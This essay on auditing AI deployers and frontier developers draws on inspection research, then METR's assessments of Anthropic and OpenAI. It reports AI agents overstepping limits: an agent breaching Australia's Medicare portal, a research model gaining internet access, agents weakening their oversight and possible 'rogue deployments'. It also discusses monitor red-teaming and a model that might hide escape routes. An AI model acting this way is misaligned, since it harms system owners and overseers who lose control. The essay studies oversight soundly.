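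An authority might still accept more harm in exchange for the benefits of a freer agent. If an incident costs $1 million under the strict limit and $10 million under the looser one, the looser limit adds an average of about $52,000 a year in incident costs for each organization that passes the strong audit, and about $231,000 for each that passes the weaker one. The hospital group's agent might save enough clinician time to justify the first cost but not the second. Both costs would be higher if staff also became less attentive under the looser limit.

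### Whether inspections make organizations safer

Comparing inspected workplaces with others doesn't reliably show what inspections achieve. Inspectors often visit after an accident or complaint, so the workplaces they see may be unusually dangerous. Some would also improve after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparisons can therefore produce highly inaccurate results.

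California provided a better test because its safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed sales, employment or firms' survival.

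The three researchers later found a similar effect across much of the United States. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a federal program that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9 percent. The researchers estimate that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

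This is strong evidence that inspections can make workplaces safer. It supports inspecting AI deployers, but only weakly supports loosening their limits. If inspections cut AI incidents by the same 9 percent, the risk in the example above would fall only from 5 percent to about 4.6 percent. The California inspectors could also issue fines, so an AI auditor who can only make recommendations might achieve less.

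Part of an inspection's effect may last only as long as the visit. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during Joint Commission inspections with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03 percent of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the other weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the figure fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. Mortality returned to its earlier level after the inspectors left, according to PSNet's summary.

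The difference is small, but it applies to thousands of patients, and the researchers found no matching change in how many patients arrived. Staff were probably more careful because someone was watching. An auditor may therefore see better care than patients normally get, even on a surprise visit. At the hospital group, an auditor could partly avoid this problem by checking the agent's logs for ten ordinary nights from the past six months.

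### When the audited organization pays the auditor

The strongest evidence about auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories, selected at random. For two years, the regulator assigned these factories' auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

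Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, but when the measurements were repeated, 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and much of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

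The old audits were almost useless for deciding whom to trust. Of every 100 factories, 93 passed, and if the 7 that failed were all really over the limit, 52 of those that passed were too. Without the audit result, a regulator would have put the chance of a violation at 59 percent. A pass would have lowered it only to 56 percent.

The experiment tested the changes together, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. An authority for AI agents could still copy most of them. It would collect a fee from the hospital group, choose the auditor itself and send a second auditor to repeat a random tenth of the tests. An auditor who falsely passed 20 organizations would then have an 88 percent chance of facing at least one repeat test. The second auditor would have to repeat the tests quickly, because a different result could otherwise reflect a problem the group had fixed or created since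 the first test.

Better information doesn't help much if the regulator fails to act on it. In a later experiment in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues had the regulator inspect some factories about twice as often as usual. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution barely fell. The regulator tended to punish only extreme violations, and its staff were already good at choosing which factories to inspect to find them. An authority should therefore decide in advance how each kind of audit failure will change the limit on an organization's AI autonomy.

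### A factory fire after certification

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. The Italian company RINA issued the certificate but relied on a local firm for the inspection. Many workers could not escape because exits were locked and windows had bars.

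A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson. That does little to excuse the certifiers, because a usable exit protects people however a fire begins. The disaster shows that a recent certificate from a well-known company can be wrong about something an inspector could check by trying a door, though one case can't show how often certified factories are unsafe.

The error was easier to make because the chain of responsibility was long. The factory's foreign customers could rely on the certificate, the certifier relied on its local partner, and the partner relied on what the factory let it see. A hospital that relied on its software vendor's certificate would be in a similar position. An auditor of the hospital group should personally press the agent's off switch during a night shift and time how long the agent takes to stop, because a written procedure for stopping it is useless if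 nobody on duty has the password.

### When passing brings money

Mexico's experience suggests that valuable certificates can be unreliable even when government officials assess the hospitals. Until the end of 2019, only accredited hospitals could treat people covered by the public insurance program Seguro Popular and receive its funds. The money went to state governments, which therefore had an incentive to get their hospitals accredited.

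Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, examined yearly records from public hospitals between 2000 and 2017, by which time 542 of 962 were accredited. They compared each hospital's results before and after accreditation, and accredited hospitals with similar unaccredited ones. After accreditation, deaths in hospitals run by health ministries rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges. Hospital-acquired bloodstream infections fell, but the researchers found no significant improvement in quality overall.

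It is unclear why deaths rose. Accredited hospitals may have attracted sicker patients, though Gutiérrez and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the rise, because deaths from heart attacks also increased. Many of the hospitals were short of money, and accreditation did not guarantee them more funding. The researchers also cite evidence that some hospitals passed by using mobile equipment and staff, or by sharing them with other hospitals.

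An AI deployer could do the same with staff. The new firm might hire two experienced clinicians for the week of the audit and let them go afterwards. The agent's software could detect this by requiring a named clinician to log in at the start of each shift, and the firm's limit would fall if nobody did.

Firms can game outside ratings in a different way. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) studies models that predict how a proposed repair would change a company's security rating. Such a model could help the hospital group decide what to fix first. A careless firm could also use it to find the cheapest repairs that raise its score, and leave more dangerous faults unfixed if the rating company can't see them.

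An authority can make audits harder to game by changing what it checks each time. It can publish the standard but keep secret which drugs and nights auditors will choose when they plant errors.

### Records that discourage reporting

A clean record may mean that an organization had no incidents, failed to notice them, or didn't report them. An authority that bases permission on the record rewards all three. Suppose the hospital group and the new firm each have ten serious incidents in a year. The group's staff find and report nine, while the firm reports three. A rule that lowered an organization's limit after five reported incidents would punish the group but not the firm.

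Statistical models can't easily correct for under-reporting. Liu and colleagues believe that organizations vastly under-report security incidents. They tested what would happen if random victims hid their incidents, and their model's performance did not change. But under-reporting probably isn't random, because organizations that monitor their systems poorly are likely to miss more incidents.

Even the Ontario certificate results may partly reflect how firms recorded injuries. Macpherson and colleagues found that injuries causing lost time fell more at certified firms than at uncertified ones, but injuries without lost time did not. Certification may have prevented the more serious injuries. Some certified firms may also have given injured employees lighter duties instead of sending them home, so that their injuries were counted as ones without lost time.

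Penalties for hiding incidents have to be very large to work if reporting is expensive. Suppose the looser limit is worth $500,000 a year to the hospital group, which would lose it for a year if it reported an incident or was caught hiding one. If a hidden incident had a 20 percent chance of being discovered, a group that cared only about money would hide it unless the extra penalty for hiding exceeded $2 million. If reporting instead led to a short suspension costing $50,000, the group would do better to report even with no extra penalty, because a 20 percent chance of losing $500,000 is an expected loss of $100,000.

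Similarly, American pilots can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize them for accidental violations they report within ten days. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed, and the regulator can learn about dangers before they cause a crash.

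An AI authority couldn't ignore a reported incident, because patients might still be at risk. It could restrict the agent until staff had fixed the cause, then restore the earlier limit without counting the report against the organization. It should be stricter about incidents that a pharmacist or patient discovered first, especially if the organization's own logs had recorded them for weeks. This approach would give the hospital group credit for finding nine of its ten incidents. It would still miss incidents that nobody finds, so the authority also needs planted errors.

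### The missing data on AI

Evidence on how monitoring relates to AI incidents is still limited. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closest to studying the question. It used automated analysis of reports of 480 incidents from the public AI Incident Database to look for evidence of practices that European law and an American government framework call for. In 77.1 percent of cases, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

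Organizations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of these, 87.5 percent showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3 percent of those found by journalists, users or other outsiders. Some of this gap comes from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues judged compliance partly from how each incident was detected, so an incident caught by internal monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. They also acknowledge that the 24 may come from unusually well-run organizations, and that companies may fix many incidents that never become public.

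The sample contains only incidents, which is its most important limit. If the hospital group's agent renewed 100,000 prescriptions safely, the group would not appear in the database. Researchers can use such data to describe how failures happen, but not to determine whether organizations with good monitoring have fewer of them. Reports also seldom describe an organization's controls in detail, so a report that doesn't mention monitoring is only weak evidence that the organization didn't monitor its agent.

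*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) checks whether public reports of incidents and evaluations, published between January 2025 and September 2026, each include the quantities needed to estimate a risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organizations define, classify and report incidents inconsistently, which makes them hard to compare. For example, one hospital might count every wrong prescription renewal as an incident, while another counts only those that harmed a patient.

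A useful study would follow many deployers from the date of an audit, including those that never have an incident. It would record the full audit results, how many tasks each agent performed and what it was allowed to do. Some of the incident reports should come from sources the deployer doesn't control, such as pharmacies and insurers. The study would need about 900 organizations that passed the audit and 900 that failed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between yearly incident risks of 5 percent and 2.5 percent.

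Comparing those groups would still not show how much harm a looser limit adds. An authority could measure this by randomly choosing which of the organizations that passed get the looser limit first, while the rest wait a year. It should start with low-risk tasks, such as rescheduling appointments, so that if the audit turns out to predict very little, patients miss visits rather than receive dangerous drugs.

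## AI companies as deployers of their own models

If the hospital group wants its agent to act more freely, several outsiders can refuse, including the state, which could keep the old limit, and the developer, which could close the group's account. A developer that uses its own newest model internally generally needs nobody's permission. It also uses its strongest models before anyone else, holds most of the evidence about them, and usually decides for itself whether it is ready.

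Outsiders may not know that a model an AI company is using internally exists. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

Early internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that some staff began using before release. They saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company paused access. It then built new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole run rather than single steps, and restored limited access. This was sensible, but OpenAI alone decided when to pause and resume access.

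Developers also write many of the standards they apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, notes that the company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The company's definition could be stricter than the law's, but outsiders need to see how OpenAI applies it. Public grades such as the AI Safety Index can't show this, since they rely mostly on public evidence.

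### What frontier AI audits would cover

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because those models can also cause harm.

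The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What auditors rely on | What they could establish | When it could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is accurate | Now, for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
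| AAL-3 | Fewer unchecked assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little that they have not checked | That the company is not deceiving them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that staff review every risky action its internal agents take. An AAL-1 auditor might test the review system on examples the developer supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview reviewers and inspect records from several teams. The auditor could rule out the possibility that a team was running unreviewed agents on undisclosed machines only at AAL-4. An authority that gave a developer more freedom after an audit today would therefore still be trusting the developer not to hide something serious.

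Auditors would need access to the models' internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. Shajari proposes a similar rule for agents' permissions.

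Several contributors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit if audits become common. The proposal does address the danger of weak auditors by calling for an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, that could revoke accreditation.

### Who has examined the developers

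No developer appears to have completed an audit this broad. The evaluator METR has done some of the closest work, in pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

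METR has also tested the systems meant to catch such behavior. One employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. METR and Redwood Research also found vulnerabilities in a three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

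Other reviews have been much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. It has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators. TechFeed reported that Anthropic also asked METR in September to investigate incidents involving Claude agents.

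Giving evaluators more access creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but developers could reasonably ask how an evaluator will protect their secrets.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its most detailed examination of a single company, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, but did not use the unreleased models. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

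METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup to AI, though Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff did not agree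 on the share.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training computation, so if AI speeds up only the methods, progress on methods must rise by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments:

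rate of finding better methods ∝ √(research labor × computation for experiments)

If computation for experiments grows no faster than before, labor must increase about four to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times because ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If these figures are roughly right, a researcher who does ten days' work in one has about a tenth as much time to check each piece.

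#### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI accelerates progress. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's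 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

METR had also disagreed with Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the February version of the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with vague questions. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing, in the week of METR's November assessment, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

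The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the wording mattered more than the measurement. A company whose freedom depended on staying below two would have a strong reason to describe its result as below two. A regulator could reduce that temptation by treating the threshold as reached whenever the plausible range includes it.

#### The redactions

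Anthropic could redact any confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose which depended on redacted material, but it could not publish important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is credible, since methods that speed up AI research are valuable and potentially dangerous, but it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors and the public. Under the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a company could publish a redacted report while giving the full one to its board and,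 in some cases, regulators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. An evaluator with no right to that information can only report that the check did not happen. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. An unpaid evaluator can therefore face some of the same pressure as an auditor who fears losing a customer.

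### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI has also described agents weakening the systems meant to oversee them.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is worrying because it suggests weak monitoring if OpenAI noticed the breach late, and raises doubts about the company's openness if it noticed earlier and waited to report it.

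California's 15-day reporting rule would probably not have helped, because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Its reports also go to the state. A better rule would require a developer whose agent enters a system without permission to tell the system's owner within a few days of finding out.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more serious interruption in September. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It then made several changes:

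- Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers around it.
- A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
- Staff must write safety cases, as companies do for self-driving cars in California.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

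Removing the internet connection is probably the most valuable change, because it works even when nobody is watching. The stop system is useful only once someone notices a problem, which took up to three days in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Using models to test the barriers could find flaws quickly, but a model trying to escape might not report the best route. Outsiders would need to read the safety cases before an authority could give OpenAI much credit for them.

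Such precautions take substantial computation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that monitoring under changes OpenAI had announced in August required about 20 percent extra computation during development. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that computation to build better models.

### Why incident counts can't rank companies

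The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how much it uses its agents, how hard it looks for incidents and how many it chooses to disclose. Anthropic, for example, found its first three cases of unauthorized access only by searching about 141,000 test runs. OpenAI's 19 published cases therefore do not show that its agents are more dangerous than those of a company that has published two.

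In this illustrative comparison, Company B's agents cause incidents five times as often:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks its agents perform | 10 million | 2 million |
| Actual incidents | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents it finds | 20 | 4 |
| Incidents it publishes | 20 | 2 |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 4 | 20 |
| Published incidents per million tasks | 2 | 1 |

Company A publishes ten times as many incidents as Company B because it looks harder and discloses everything it finds. Dividing by the number of tasks narrows the gap, but A still looks twice as dangerous. An authority that relied on published counts would therefore give B more freedom.

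A fairer comparison would have one evaluator use the same method to search a random sample of each company's runs for incidents. If one company's agents caused three incidents per 100,000 runs and another's caused six, the evaluator would need about 800,000 runs from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Software could do much of the searching, but the companies would have to hand over the logs. Even then, the incident rates might differ because the companies give their agents very different work.

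### Freedom as a reward for developers

Proposals to reward trusted developers have so far offered fairly modest benefits. Ball's certification plan would protect a developer from some lawsuits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements, so a developer with a good audit could win more contracts. An authority could go further and let a developer with a strong audit give its internal agents more autonomy.

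Tying permitted autonomy to a developer's trustworthiness would give companies a reason to spend money on monitoring beyond the legal minimum. But the authority would have to rely on evidence that the developer controls, and no feasible audit can currently rule out serious deception. A good record with older models would also be weak evidence of whether staff could catch a new one that hid what it was doing. And a developer under commercial pressure may take risks whose harm falls mostly on other people, as it did in the Medicare breach.

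### Amodei's plan for a waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed rules for all frontier developers, though he opposes a general pause. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

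Unlike rules triggered by a public release, the waiting period directly addresses internal use. It would give evaluators time to study a model before it influenced its successor, however good the developer's reputation. But if Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, it could lose up to six months of progress at the earlier rate during a 90-day wait. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to argue that a new model was not "much stronger", and the dispute over 1.97 and 2 suggests that this would be hard to settle.

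Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could more easily afford inside evaluators than a new competitor could. But the waiting period would apply to Anthropic too, and would probably set the leading developers back most. A more practical problem is that a careful company would wait as long as a careless one, and so would gain nothing from better monitoring. An authority could shorten the wait based on how well the model itself did in tests, rather than on the company's record.

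### A self-regulatory body

Another proposal is to create an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under government supervision. Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, support a version of this proposal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has helped develop one. Thomas (2026) works out many of the details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

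Under one proposal, American developers with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join an oversight body. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board by two or three. Its staff would audit companies from the selection of training data onward. Even a model meant only for internal use would have to pass safety tests before deployment. A government supervisor would approve the body's rules and could write its own if the body failed to act. A charge on compute providers would fund the body, making it less dependent on any one developer.

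Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who could raise concerns directly with the body's board. Those who signed off on evaluations might need a license from the body. Boeing's delegates reported to Boeing managers, so direct access to the board would be an improvement, although the officers would still depend on the developer for their salaries.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that companies that could benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It wants the government to set the standards and, at first, to check compliance itself, because no private market for such checks exists yet. Thomas replies that rival developers would want one another scrutinized, and that Congress is unlikely to let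 an ordinary agency pay engineers about $1 million a year. Rivals have that incentive, but they also share an interest in rules that cost little to follow, so the independent majority on the board matters more.

An essay from the Cato Institute raises the opposite concern, that the government would gradually take over industry self-regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission at first had mostly a backup role in regulating stock exchanges, but Congress greatly expanded its powers in 1975. A federal appeals court found that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, probably can't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the commission reviews the case. A similar body for AI might need the government's agreement to block a dangerous model quickly.

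The essay instead proposes several private bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. These bodies could develop deeper expertise, but the essay acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient one. An internal agent that can both find software flaws and evade its monitors would also not fall clearly under any one body. The essay proposes that the Commerce Department's AI testing center handle questions that span several subjects.

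A developer's record would still matter under Thomas's plan, but mainly as a reason for tighter control, since the body could impose stricter monitoring on repeat offenders. It would treat Company A, which published 20 incidents, as the repeat offender and leave Company B alone, unless the body was more lenient about violations that companies reported themselves.
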